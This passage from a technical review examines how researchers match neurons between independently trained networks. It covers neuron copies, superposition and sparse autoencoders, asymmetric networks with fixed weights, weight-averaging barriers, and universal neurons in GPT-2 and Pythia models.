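Since the slope of softplus at x is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the pair computes approximately x/(1 + e^(−x)), a useful function called SiLU. The two neurons have a correlation very close to 1, so any grouping by response would merge them. Their outgoing weights add to zero, so the rule for zero groups would then delete them. A researcher who groups neurons should therefore merge each group in the network itself and check that the network's output stays the same.

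The 2025 experiments also suggest that exact duplicates are less common than the theory of zero-loss students might imply. In networks of one to five neurons without offsets, between 10% and 30% of training runs ended with duplicates. When the neurons had offsets, as they do in most real networks, runs almost never ended with duplicates. These networks were too small to fit their targets perfectly, so the result does not rule out duplicates in very wide networks.

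### Networks with more features than neurons

A student network with fewer neurons than its teacher can't copy every teacher neuron. Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (2023), in *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?*, studied students of n neurons that imitate a larger teacher of k neurons. For one particular activation function and a teacher whose neurons have perpendicular incoming weights, they compared solutions in which each student neuron either copies one teacher neuron or averages several. In the best of these, n − 1 student neurons are copies and the last one averages all the remaining teacher neurons. With k = 6 and n = 4, one student might copy teacher neurons 1, 2 and 3 and average the rest, while another copies 4, 5 and 6 and averages 1, 2 and 3, so that no neuron in either student has an exact counterpart in the other.

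Many researchers believe that networks also store features in superposition, which means that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature has its own pattern of activity across several neurons, so each neuron responds to several features. This works if few features are active at once, because the network can then usually identify them from the overall pattern.

In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla calculate what superposition does to a one-to-one score. Let Z be a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each of F features, which holds the strength of each feature in each input. Network a has N neurons, with responses Y_a = ZA_a. Column i of the mixing matrix A_a is the recipe for neuron i, the weight it gives to each feature. Network b has the same features but different recipes, so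 Y_b = ZA_b. Assume that the features are uncorrelated, with ZᵀZ equal to the identity matrix, and that each recipe has length one. The table of correlations between the neurons of the two networks is then

Y_aᵀY_b = A_aᵀZᵀZA_b = A_aᵀA_b.

The correlation between two neurons is therefore the dot product of their recipes, and

one-to-one score = (1/N) max over π of Σ_i (A_aᵀA_b)(i, π(i)).

The score is 1 only if both networks use the same recipes, in any order. Suppose a neuron in network a responds to one feature, with the recipe (1, 0, 0), and its partner in network b mixes three features equally, with the recipe (1, 1, 1)/√3. Their correlation is 1/√3, or about 0.58. If the partner mixes n features equally, the correlation is 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two features and 0.5 for four.

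The score can also be low when both networks mix the same number of features. Here are two networks that each store six features, x₁ to x₆, in three neurons:

| Neuron | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ − x₂ | x₃ − x₂ |
| 2 | x₃ − x₄ | x₅ − x₄ |
| 3 | x₅ − x₆ | x₁ − x₆ |

Suppose the features are independent, equally variable and never negative, and that at most one is active at a time. The active feature can then be identified from either network. In network A, for example, neuron 1 responds positively when x₁ is active and negatively when x₂ is. But each neuron in A shares only one of its two features with any neuron in B, so the correlations between neurons in A and B are at most about 0.5, and so is the one-to-one score. Semi-matching gives the same result. Grouping does not help because no two neurons in the same network respond alike.

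The minus signs are essential. If neuron 1 of network A computed x₁ + x₂, the network could not distinguish those two features. Network B can, so the low score would be at least partly correct.

Signs also cause a problem with the formula. Longon and colleagues say the score is 1 if the recipes are the same up to their order and sign, but under their definition a change of sign can lower the score. Suppose network a has the recipes x₁ and x₂, and network b has −x₁ and −x₂. The correct pairs have a correlation of −1, so the best matching pairs each neuron with the wrong partner, for a score of 0. Using the absolute value of the correlation would give 1. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test suite for SAEs with known features, also uses an absolute value, matching features by the absolute value of their cosine.

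### Toy networks with 64 known features

To test whether separately trained networks mix the same features differently, Longon and colleagues generated about ten million inputs with 64 features each. Every feature had a 10% chance of being active, with a strength between 0 and 1. They trained two networks of each size (8, 16 and 32 neurons), from different random starts, to compress the 64 numbers and rebuild them. Training penalised errors on some features more than on others.

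The recipes can be read directly from the weights of such a network. Longon and colleagues looked only at the features that both networks stored, and matched each neuron to the neuron in the other network with the most similar recipe. Almost all of these similarities were below 0.5, so the networks had stored the same features in different mixtures.

They then trained an SAE with 64 features on each network and compared the SAE features instead of the neurons, using soft matching, which amounts to one-to-one matching here. The score rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons. It approached the correct value of 1 for the 32-neuron networks, which both stored nearly all 64 features. This is direct evidence that a one-to-one score for neurons can understate what two networks share.

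With 8 neurons, the score fell. Longon and colleagues suspect that the two small networks shared few stored features, in which case the lower score may be more accurate. A separate check is consistent with this. At all three sizes, the SAE features resembled the true features more closely than the neurons did, so the SAEs had not simply added noise.

SAE features outnumber neurons and are active less often, which might change the score regardless of what the features represent. As a control, the researchers replaced one of the two trained SAEs with an SAE of the same design but random weights, and matched its features to those of the other network's trained SAE. This isolates the effect of training one of the SAEs.

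### Image networks and brain data

Longon and colleagues repeated the comparison on the image classifiers ResNet50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, again with pairs trained from different random starts. Replacing neurons with SAE features raised the soft matching score in both transformer layers they tested, and more in the deeper one. In ResNet50, the replacement raised the score in a deep layer but lowered it in an intermediate one.

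They suggest that the intermediate layer has simpler features with little superposition, so the SAE's errors outweigh its benefits. This is plausible but hard to test without known features. If a rise counts as evidence of superposition and a fall as evidence of its absence, no result could count against the theory. The researchers also acknowledge that an SAE might construct new features instead of separating existing ones.

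They also found gains with linear regression, which uses a weighted sum of all the units in one network to predict each neuron in the other. Only the first network needs an SAE, since the weighted sum can mix its features again to fit the second network's neurons. Using SAEs on both networks usually made the predictions worse than using neurons on both, probably because the two SAEs' errors add up.

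The same method improved predictions of brain activity in a region that handles high-level vision. The activity was recorded in a scanner while people each viewed 10,000 photographs. For the first of four people, SAE features predicted the responses 13.9% better than neurons did for ResNet50 and 3.5% better for the transformer. The other three showed similar patterns. These gains support the idea that SAEs make features easier to extract, but they provide little evidence about one-to-one scores, because regression does not pair units.

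Mixing features within neurons also affects measures that ignore individual neurons. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) studies two common ones, representational similarity analysis and centred kernel alignment, which compare how each network's responses differ between inputs. It derives the expected score for two networks that mix the same features at random. For 64 features and normally distributed mixing weights, the formula gives about 0.11 with 8 neurons, 0.20 with 16 and 0.33 with 32. In simulations, two networks that shared only some features could score higher than two with identical features if the second pair packed its features into fewer neurons.

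Liu and colleagues also report that SAE features raised alignment between pairs of large vision models. However, they trained these SAEs partly to rebuild one model's activations from the other's features, so some of the increase may come from that training.

### Which repair works for which cause

Copies, zero groups and superposition can all lower a one-to-one score, but they need different corrections:

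| Cause of the low score | Group neurons that respond alike | Also drop groups whose outgoing weights cancel | Use an ideal SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different numbers of copies | Works | Works | Works |
| Zero groups | Does not work | Works | Does not work |
| Superposition | Does not work | Does not work | Works |

An ideal SAE would represent each set of copies with one feature, because neurons that always respond together form a single direction of activity. It would keep the features of zero groups, because it is trained on the layer's activity and its training doesn't use outgoing weights.

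Real SAEs can fall far short of this ideal. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four SAE designs, each with exactly 3,200 features, on generated data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some true features were much more common than others, as in real data, three designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four still accounted for 71% of the variation in the data, so an SAE can reconstruct data well without finding most of the true features. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three designs recovered almost none.

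Longon and colleagues used TopK SAEs on toy data in which every feature was equally common, and they gave each SAE the correct number of features. These conditions are unusually favourable. With realistic frequencies, two SAEs might both find the common features and miss the rare ones. They would then get a high matching score whether or not the networks share the rare features.

Even when the true features are known, the recovery rate depends on the matching rule. Korznikov and colleagues use semi-matching from the true features to the SAE features. *SynthSAEBench* uses one-to-one matching, which gives only as many pairs as the smaller set has features, and averages over those pairs. Its standard data has 16,384 true features, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes tests on that data with SAEs of 4,096 features. An SAE of that size could get a perfect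 one-to-one score while missing three quarters of the true features.

The score also depends on what one compares. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses one measure for the directions of SAE features and another for when they are active. According to the survey, the two measures give their best scores at different levels of sparsity.

### Untested conditions

Students that imitate the same teacher compute the same function by design. Two networks trained separately on labelled pictures usually disagree on some inputs, and there may be no smaller network whose neurons both contain. Experimenters also choose how much wider the students are than the teacher. For an ordinary trained network, nobody knows the smallest width that could compute the same function, so nobody can tell how many of its neurons are spare.

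The theory of superposition assumes that features are uncorrelated, but real features often occur together, like wheels and roads. Liu and colleagues point out that their random mixtures of features are a worst case, and that networks with similar designs may mix features in similar ways. The rotation test by Khosla and Williams supports this, since single neurons matched above chance. If networks tend to use similar mixtures, superposition would lower their one-to-one scores less than it does in the toy models.

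## Experiments that make neurons non-interchangeable

A one-to-one score searches over every ordering of the hidden units because a unit's position in a plain layer has no meaning. But the wiring in many practical networks rules out some of these orderings, and researchers have built networks that allow only one.

### Where the architecture restricts relabelling

Input and output units cannot move. Hidden units can usually move, but a residual connection ties their positions in different layers together. It adds a block's input x to what the block computes, position by position:

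y = x + g(x).

A residual block adds its output g(x) to its input x, so if units 5 and 9 trade places in x, they must also trade places in g(x) and in the output of every later block that adds to the same running total. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues had to allow for this in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) when they matched ResNets, which are image classifiers with residual connections. They used one shared permutation for each group of blocks, and separate permutations only for the channels between the two layers inside each block.

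In a transformer, attention layers divide their internal dimensions into heads. Each head compares two parts of the input by taking the dot product q·k of a query vector and a key vector. Swapping whole heads, or dimensions within a head, doesn't change the network's output. But a single dimension cannot move to another head, because it would then contribute to a different dot product. For this reason, when Lim and colleagues represented networks as graphs in 2023, they labelled each dimension's node with its head.

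Within an attention head, the query and key dimensions can be mixed as well as reordered. For any invertible matrix A, replacing q with Aq and k with (A⁻¹)ᵀk leaves their dot product unchanged. One network's query dimensions can therefore be linear combinations of those in an equivalent network, and matching the dimensions one-to-one would not reveal that the networks are equivalent.

Sparse wiring also restricts relabelling. If one neuron receives inputs 1 and 2 and another receives inputs 3 and 4, swapping the two neurons along with their weights would require connections that the design lacks. A design that fixes some weights at particular values restricts relabelling too.

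### Asymmetric networks

Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, built networks without permutation symmetry and compared them with ordinary ones. In their main design, they fix some randomly chosen incoming weights of each neuron before training. The weights of a layer are

W′ = M ⊙ W + (1 − M) ⊙ F,

where ⊙ multiplies two tables entry by entry. M is a table of ones and zeros. Where M is 1, training can change the weight. Where M is 0, the weight keeps its value from F. Separately trained copies share M and F and differ only in the starting values of W.

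Lim and colleagues proved that if the fixed weights are zero and the rows of M are all different and each contain at least one 1, no relabelling of the hidden units preserves the wiring. The proof goes through the layers in order. Since the inputs cannot move, relabelling the first hidden layer only reorders the rows of M, which changes M because the rows all differ. The first hidden layer therefore cannot move, and the same argument applies to the next layer.

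In practice they used nonzero fixed weights. They found that these had to be much larger than the trained weights. For example, the fixed weights had a standard deviation of 1 when the trained weights had a standard deviation of about 0.03. The theorem does not cover this case.

Their other design changes the activation function σ instead of the weights. Permutation symmetry depends on σ acting on each number separately, so they replaced σ with a function that multiplies each number by a gate between 0 and 1. Each gate depends on its own fixed random mixture of all the numbers in the layer.

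To see whether separately trained copies put the same features in the same positions, Lim and colleagues averaged the weights of two copies, θ_A and θ_B, and measured the barrier, which is how much worse the averaged network performs:

barrier = L(½θ_A + ½θ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)).

L is the loss on test data. If neuron 17 has a different role in each copy, averaging blends two unrelated sets of weights, and the barrier should be high. For comparison, the researchers also averaged ordinary networks after aligning them with the methods of Ainsworth and colleagues.

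| Network | Ordinary | Ordinary, aligned | Changed activation function | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 3.29 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 0.93 |
| ResNet, 8 times as wide | 2.64 | 0.51 | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Graph network | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Networks with fixed weights had lower barriers without alignment than ordinary networks had with alignment. Limits of the alignment method may partly explain this. Ainsworth and colleagues had already found that the method works poorly in narrow networks, and they could not tell whether their search missed the right permutation or some other symmetry was involved.

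In a separate collection of small ResNets, trained asymmetric networks were farther apart on average than ordinary ones (0.0051 per weight, compared with 0.0034), so the low barriers do not mean that training led to nearly the same weights each time.

Asymmetry also made training harder. Ordinary ResNets took an average of 11 epochs (passes through the data) to reach 70% training accuracy, while the most asymmetric ones took up to 72. In the collection of small ResNets, ordinary networks averaged 73.8% accuracy on test images and asymmetric ones 64.0%. Asymmetric graph networks had a gap of under one point between training and validation accuracy, compared with 13 points for ordinary ones, but they overfitted less because their training accuracy was lower. Their validation accuracy was also slightly worse. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that such large fixed weights may affect training in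 ways unrelated to symmetry.

Fixing the neurons' offsets at different values is a simpler method that should also stop the neurons from being interchangeable, but it raised the average barrier for ResNets from 3.3 to between 3.8 and 10.6, depending on the range of the offsets. Making neurons formally distinct was therefore not enough to give them consistent roles.

### What a neuron can compute, and at what cost

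Bürgin and colleagues call neurons identifiable if they consistently learn the same features across separate training runs. Their explanation is that in an ordinary layer, the random starting weights determine which neuron learns which feature, so the assignment changes from run to run.

The weights of an asymmetric layer can be written as F + D ⊙ W, where F and D are fixed and training changes only W. This form covers networks with fixed weights, as well as sparse networks, where F is zero. It also covers the method in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, which adds a fixed random number to every weight and applies weight decay only to the trainable part. Weight decay then pulls each neuron's weights towards their own random values instead of towards zero.

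When the researchers started training with some hidden neurons identical, ordinary networks got stuck, as Ziyin's theorem about identical units predicts. With the random numbers added, the initial share of identical neurons no longer affected the final result. Asymmetric networks may therefore contain fewer exactly identical neurons than ordinary ones.

Two properties of a neuron determine whether it is identifiable. One is the set of functions it can compute on the inputs that actually occur. A neuron with no connection to a certain pixel, for instance, may still be able to recover that pixel's brightness from neighbouring pixels that vary with it. The other is what Bürgin and colleagues call the realisation cost of a function h for neuron i:

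cost_i(h) = the smallest ‖w‖ for which neuron i computes h on all inputs that occur.

Here w is the list of the neuron's trainable weights, and ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the neuron cannot compute h, the cost is infinite. Cost matters because weight decay favours small weights, and gradient-based training tends to favour them even without weight decay.

Their example has two neurons and four inputs. The inputs depend on only two independent quantities, s and t:

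x = (s, εs, t, εt), with ε between 0 and 1.

Neuron 1 connects only to the first and fourth inputs, and neuron 2 only to the second and third. They therefore compute

- neuron 1: σ(w₁s + w₄εt)
- neuron 2: σ(w₂εs + w₃t)

Suppose the next layer needs the features σ(s) and σ(t). Neuron 1 can compute σ(s) with w₁ = 1 and w₄ = 0. Neuron 2 needs w₂ = 1/ε for the same feature, because its only information about s comes from the weak second input. The reverse is true of σ(t). The total squared weight for the two possible assignments is:

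| ε | Neuron 1 computes σ(s), neuron 2 computes σ(t) | The other way round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 200 |
| 0 | 2 | Impossible |

The wiring is the same in every row, and the two neurons share no inputs. When ε is 1, the inputs are (s, s, t, t), so either neuron can compute anything the other can with the same total squared weight. The neurons are structurally distinct but exchangeable on the data, and their roles may differ between training runs. When ε is 0.1, either neuron can still compute either feature, but exchanging their roles multiplies the total squared weight by 100. Weight decay then strongly favours one assignment, so the roles are likely to be the same in every run.

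This argument compares the costs of finished networks, so it does not show that training always reaches the lower-cost assignment. Bürgin and colleagues leave the training process to future work.

### Why missing connections have little effect

Whether missing connections separate the neurons depends on how widely the information is spread across the inputs. Bürgin and colleagues measure this spread by coherence, which is close to 1 when a single input carries nearly all the information about some direction in which the data vary, and low when many inputs share it. In the example, the coherence is 1/(1 + ε²), which is 0.5 for ε = 1 and 1 for ε = 0. They prove that when coherence is low enough, randomly removing connections leaves all neurons with nearly the same costs. Coherence was low in ordinary networks trained on handwritten digits, especially in the later layers.

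Large fixed weights work differently. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that every weight consists of a fixed part plus a trainable part, and that the inputs vary in every direction. If neuron i has fixed weights v_i and needs total weights a_i to compute its feature, the trainable part must be a_i − v_i. Exchanging the features of neurons i and j adds

2(a_i − a_j)·(v_i − v_j)

to the total squared weight. With a single input, for example, suppose the fixed weights are 3 and −3 and the features need total weights of 4 and −2. The trainable parts are 1 and 1, with a total squared weight of 2. After an exchange, they would be −5 and 7, with a total of 74, and the formula correctly gives the difference as 2 × 6 × 6 = 72. Both neurons can compute both functions, but each has a much cheaper role.

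When the fixed weights are much larger than the trainable ones, a_i is close to v_i and the extra cost is about 2‖v_i − v_j‖². Roles are therefore stable if no two neurons have similar fixed weights. If the inputs vary in only k directions, only the part of v_i that lies in those directions counts. For a layer of m neurons with random fixed weights, Bürgin and colleagues prove that the smallest gap between two neurons is, with high probability, at least on the order of

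s√k · m^(−2/k),

where s is the standard deviation of the fixed weights. In two dimensions, many neurons crowd together, but in 32 dimensions there is plenty of room. Fixed offsets differ along only one dimension, so some of them are bound to be close together in a wide layer. This probably explains why fixing the offsets failed.

### Testing whether roles are fixed

To test the theory, Bürgin and colleagues trained four-layer networks with 512 neurons per hidden layer on handwritten digits, and wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 images, then averaged eight pairs of each type. With large fixed weights, averaging without alignment worked well for the digit networks and to some degree for the ResNets. When the fixed weights in the digit networks were zero, the barrier was high, as it was for ordinary networks, and alignment reduced it about as much. Lim and colleagues had proved that, in this zero-weight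 case, no relabelling preserves the wiring.

For a more direct test, the researchers compared the total correlation for neurons in the same position, Σ_i S(i, i), with the totals for the best permutation and for random permutations. As they increased the size of the fixed weights, the same-position total came close to the best total, while the random totals stayed much lower. For the networks with the changed activation function, the same-position total was no higher than the random totals, which is consistent with their higher barriers.

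They then varied k, the number of dimensions in the data. The inputs were 128 numbers long and belonged to five classes, but varied in only k directions. The layers had 64 neurons and large fixed weights.

| Dimensions of variation (k) | Crowding factor m^(−2/k) | Accuracy lost by averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.016 | 46.4 points |
| 8 | 0.35 | 15.7 points |
| 32 | 0.77 | 6.1 points |

These losses come from only two pairs of networks for each k, and changing k also changes the classification task. But the estimated increases in total weight from exchanging two neurons' roles show the same pattern, with many small increases at k = 2 and none visible at k = 32. When the fixed weights were zero, most exchanges would have added almost no weight and some would have reduced it, so training had not found the assignment of roles with the lowest total weight.

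Another experiment set the fixed weights to zero and varied the coherence. Each input had 20 positions, with two random numbers, a and b, each repeated in one to ten of them and zeros in the rest. Networks with 128 hidden neurons learned to compute relu(a + b), and each neuron had a 15% chance of connecting to any given position. Across 50 pairs of networks per setting, the barrier was low when a and b appeared once each and high when they appeared in many positions.

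The wiring probabilities help explain this. With one copy, about 72% of neurons receive neither number and only about 2% receive both, so the wiring fixes most neurons' roles. With ten copies, about 64% receive both numbers, and many of these neurons can swap roles.

The results were weaker for vision transformers. Fixing weights at zero made no visible difference to the barrier. Fixing them at values with a standard deviation of 1 substantially raised the averaged network's accuracy, but it was still well below the accuracy of the original networks. A standard deviation of 2 made training harder. The freedom to mix dimensions within attention heads may account for part of the remaining barrier.

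Strongly fixing neurons' roles also limits what a network can learn. Bürgin and colleagues prove that if training changes the weights by only a small amount relative to their fixed parts, a two-layer ReLU network stays close to one with random features and cannot approximate certain functions well. Asymmetric networks may therefore be a poor guide to how consistent features are in ordinary networks.

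### A low barrier without fixed roles

Very wide networks can be averaged with little loss of accuracy even when neurons in the same position have nothing in common. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, averaged ordinary networks without aligning them. Digit classifiers lost about 0.5 percentage points of accuracy at 16 times the standard width, and ResNets lost about 2.7 points at 32 times. Accuracy stayed high even when they randomly shuffled the neurons before averaging, so it cannot have depended on matching positions.

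Ito and colleagues found that the averaged network behaves like an ensemble, which combines the outputs of both networks. At layer ℓ, its responses are approximately

(½)^ℓ (f_A + f_B),

where f_A and f_B are the original networks' responses at that layer. This can happen when each network's weights barely react to the other network's activity. The two sets of features then pass through the averaged network side by side.

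Ordinary digit networks of the same width had a high barrier, so width alone does not explain the results for asymmetric networks. But their low barrier is weaker evidence that neurons have fixed roles than the same-position correlations are.

### Scoring networks with fixed positions

A one-to-one score does not measure whether matching features are in the same positions in both networks. Suppose two pairs of networks both score 0.90, but the average correlation between neurons in the same position is 0.88 for the first pair and 0.02 for the second. Both pairs share their features equally well, but a researcher who had labelled neuron 17 as a snout detector in one network could expect the label to hold in the other network only for the first pair.

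To keep this information, one could report

(same-position score − random score) / (one-to-one score − random score),

where the random score is the average over all permutations. If the random score is 0, this gives 0.98 for one pair and 0.02 for the other.

Shared fixed weights also provide a prediction of which neurons should correspond, which separately trained networks normally lack. This prediction serves as an answer key for index accuracy, but it is reliable only to the extent that exchanging neurons is harmful. In the two-neuron example with ε = 1, exchanging the neurons is harmless, but the key would count it as two errors.

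As with the graph correction, a score could give credit when a feature moves to another neuron that can compute it with little added penalty. This would require a cut-off, as other approximate symmetries do. The score would also have to check that the two neurons actually respond alike, because neurons that can compute the same function may not do so.

Searching over permutations is still appropriate for ordinary networks with independent random initializations. To test whether one whole network is a relabelled version of another, the search should use the same permutation wherever residual connections tie layers together, and should keep the dimensions of each attention head together. Ignoring these restrictions can only raise the score or leave it unchanged.

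## Neurons compared across independently trained networks

Researchers can't tell in advance which neurons should correspond in ordinary networks that start from different random weights, so they have to search for the best pairs. Li and colleagues did this in 2015 with four image classifiers, and later groups have extended the search to language models with 30 billion parameters.

### The 2015 image classifiers

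The four networks followed the design of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with five convolutional layers of 96 to 384 channels. AlexNet splits some layers into two halves, but Li and colleagues removed the split so that any grouping they found would come from training. They recorded every channel's responses to the validation images of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and compared each layer of one network with the same layer of another.

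In the first layer, one-to-one matching and semi-matching paired most units with the same partner, especially the units with the highest correlations. The semi-matching correlations ranged from nearly 1 for the best pair to about 0.3 for the worst. The hypothesis that one network has six face filters and the other has five concerns the units on which the two methods disagreed.

Deeper layers matched less well:

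| Convolutional layer | Channels | Units with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

Taken literally, these percentages count units that resemble no unit in the other network's layer. They would not include a surplus copy, because it would still resemble the unit matched to the other copy. Unequal numbers of copies therefore cannot explain most of the poor matches in the deeper layers.

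Li and colleagues next tested whether several units together could match a unit that no single unit matched well. They predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of the units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. In the first layer, a moderate penalty barely changed the prediction error (0.172, compared with 0.170 without a penalty), while the strongest penalty raised it to about 0.5. With penalties that balanced accuracy against sparsity, each prediction used an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. Many units without a close counterpart thus seem to correspond to a small group of units.

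The same method failed in the three deeper layers, where the errors were high even without a penalty. In the fifth layer, adding a moderate penalty lowered the error from 0.484 to 0.436. The prediction without a penalty could have used the same weights, so its higher error points to a fitting problem, such as overfitting or unfinished training. The failure is therefore weak evidence that the networks had different features.

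Finally, they clustered the units of both networks together. One second-layer cluster contained four units from one network and three from the other, all of which responded to green objects. This is the closest the study comes to direct evidence of unequal numbers. However, a correlation of just 0.2 was enough to link two units in that layer, so the green detectors may be similar units that respond most strongly to different shades or shapes, rather than copies.

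It is not obvious why single units should match at all, since a network could mix its features in countless ways and still carry the same information. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, offer an explanation for plain layered networks. The function relu(z) bends at z = 0, and a linear map cannot remove or shift that bend. If linear maps relate two networks both before and after such a function, the bends must therefore be in the same places, which forces individual units to match up to scale. The proof covers only units whose bend the data cross and the next layer uses. If a task forces a layer of d units to use at least m such bends, then

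share of matched units ≥ m/d.

If a layer has 1,000 units but needs 200 bends, only 20% of its units are guaranteed a match. The guarantee weakens as layers get wider, and the minimum score for student networks that imitate a teacher falls in the same way.

### Redundant groups in wide networks

Doimo and colleagues found redundancy in wide image classifiers without looking for similar pairs of neurons. They picked random subsets of neurons in the last hidden layer, set the layer's other neurons to zero and tested the network without retraining it. They call a subset a clone if it meets three conditions:

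- The network still makes almost no errors on its training data.
- Weighted sums of the subset's neurons reproduce the responses of the whole layer almost perfectly.
- The small errors in this reproduction are nearly uncorrelated between neurons.

The smallest clones had about 50 of 512 neurons for handwritten digits, 100 of 512 for CIFAR-10 and 200 of 1,024 for CIFAR-100, a similar image set with more classes. The layers therefore had room for about ten, five and five separate clones, respectively. The gap between the test error of larger subsets and that of an ensemble of networks shrank as 1/√w, where w is the number of neurons in the subset. The error of an average shrinks at the same rate as the number of independent measurements grows. Doimo's thesis, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, identifies the critical size with the width at which a network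 can fit its training data without errors.

Clones needed both weight decay and enough training time to form. In one CIFAR-10 network, the whole layer reached zero training error at about epoch 160, and the clones reached it over the next 20 epochs. On ImageNet, even a network with 8,192 neurons in its last hidden layer misclassified about 8% of the training images and had no clones. The networks in the 2015 study were also trained on ImageNet and were much narrower, so this kind of redundancy is unlikely to explain their low scores.

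Neurons in independently trained networks need not be duplicates of one another. Suppose a layer carries two uncorrelated features, s and t, and each neuron responds to the mixture s cos θ + t sin θ, with its own random θ. Almost any two neurons are enough to reconstruct all the others, but only about one pair in seven has a correlation above 0.9.

Even if each neuron were a noisy copy of a single feature, the noise would be a fixed part of what the neuron computes, because a trained network normally gives the same response each time it receives the same input. Doimo and colleagues showed that this part is unrelated between neurons and averages out in the classification. That justifies treating the neurons as equivalent for the task as a whole, but one neuron's "noise" could still be a response to a rare feature, since such a response would hardly affect the average error.

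### Neurons that recur in language and vision models

Early work on language models, such as the 2024 study of universal neurons in GPT-2, found that few neurons recur. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied its method to five copies of the smallest GPT-2 at three stages of training, using 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Their score for neuron i of one model against another model is

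max_j corr(i, j) − max_j corr(i, j′),

where j runs over the other model's neurons and j′ over random mixtures of the neurons in a layer. A neuron counts as universal if the difference is above 0.5. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% at the earliest stage to 5.7% at the latest. At that last stage, it was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with a threshold of 0.6, so the threshold matters more than the training stage.

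This rule is a form of semi-matching because several neurons may share a counterpart. Surplus copies of a neuron therefore cannot explain why about 94% of the neurons fail. However, the subtraction makes the rule strict, because a neuron with a correlation of 0.80 fails if the mixtures reach 0.35.

Nandan and colleagues also report that switching off the universal neurons changed the model's predictions far more than switching off all the others did. It is hard to believe that removing 94% of these neurons would barely affect a model. The result would make more sense if the control group was a smaller sample.

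The largest measurement is in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026), which compares language models of up to about 30 billion parameters on 10 million tokens, and vision models of up to about 5 billion parameters on 50,000 generated images. Two neurons match if each is the other's most correlated neuron across all layers of the other model, a rule known as mutual nearest neighbours. Searching every layer can find matches that comparing layers in order would miss. For example, one shared neuron is in the first layer of two models but in the tenth layer of GPT-2.

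The number of matched neurons grew with model size, but more slowly than the number of neurons. It was roughly proportional to the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. The cleanest comparison uses pairs of Pythia language models that differ only in their random seed:

| Parameters | Neurons | Matched neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
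| 70 million | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The rule sets no minimum correlation, so the number of pairs has to be compared with the number expected by chance. If all the similarities were independent random numbers, about half of the neurons would form mutual pairs. Real neurons within a model are not independent, and many share the same nearest neighbour, so the true chance level is much lower. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled one model's responses across positions in the text, only about 20 to 100 pairs remained. Untrained Pythia models had between 51 and 143 pairs.

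Mutual nearest-neighbour matching can undercount copies, unlike the GPT-2 rule. If one model has three copies of a neuron and another has one, at most one pair can form. If each model has three equally noisy copies and the similarities among them are random, mutual matching finds only 1.8 pairs on average. But each shared feature still produces at least one pair, as long as its copies resemble each other more than they resemble anything else. Copies therefore lower the share of matched neurons, but the shared features are still detected. The falling share in the table could in principle mean that larger models contain more copies.

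Dravid and colleagues instead explain the trend by mixing. They assume that the r-th most important feature has importance r^(−β), with β above 1, and that a model divides a limited budget for isolating features in single neurons. If s_r is how cleanly it isolates feature r, and N is the number of neurons, the model maximises

Σ r^(−β) log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN,

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that purifying an already clean feature brings little further benefit. In the solution, s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features up to rank r₀, and zero beyond it. These values add up to roughly a multiple of r₀^β, so r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β). For the Pythia pairs, where the measured power was 0.68, β would be about 1.5. Features beyond r₀ remain in mixtures that differ from model to model.

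The theory also predicts that matched neurons become more selective as models grow, while the rest stay mixed, and the measurements are consistent with this. In one test, a matched neuron picked out JavaScript from code in several languages with an F1 score of 0.98 (1 is perfect). An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection. This test compared only one neuron of each kind. Mixing seems a better explanation than copies, because the copies explanation would not predict this difference in selectivity and the 2024 study found very few literal duplicates in GPT-2.

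### If most neurons have one main job

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged the view that most neurons mix unrelated features. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them poles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and about 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that the numbers depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

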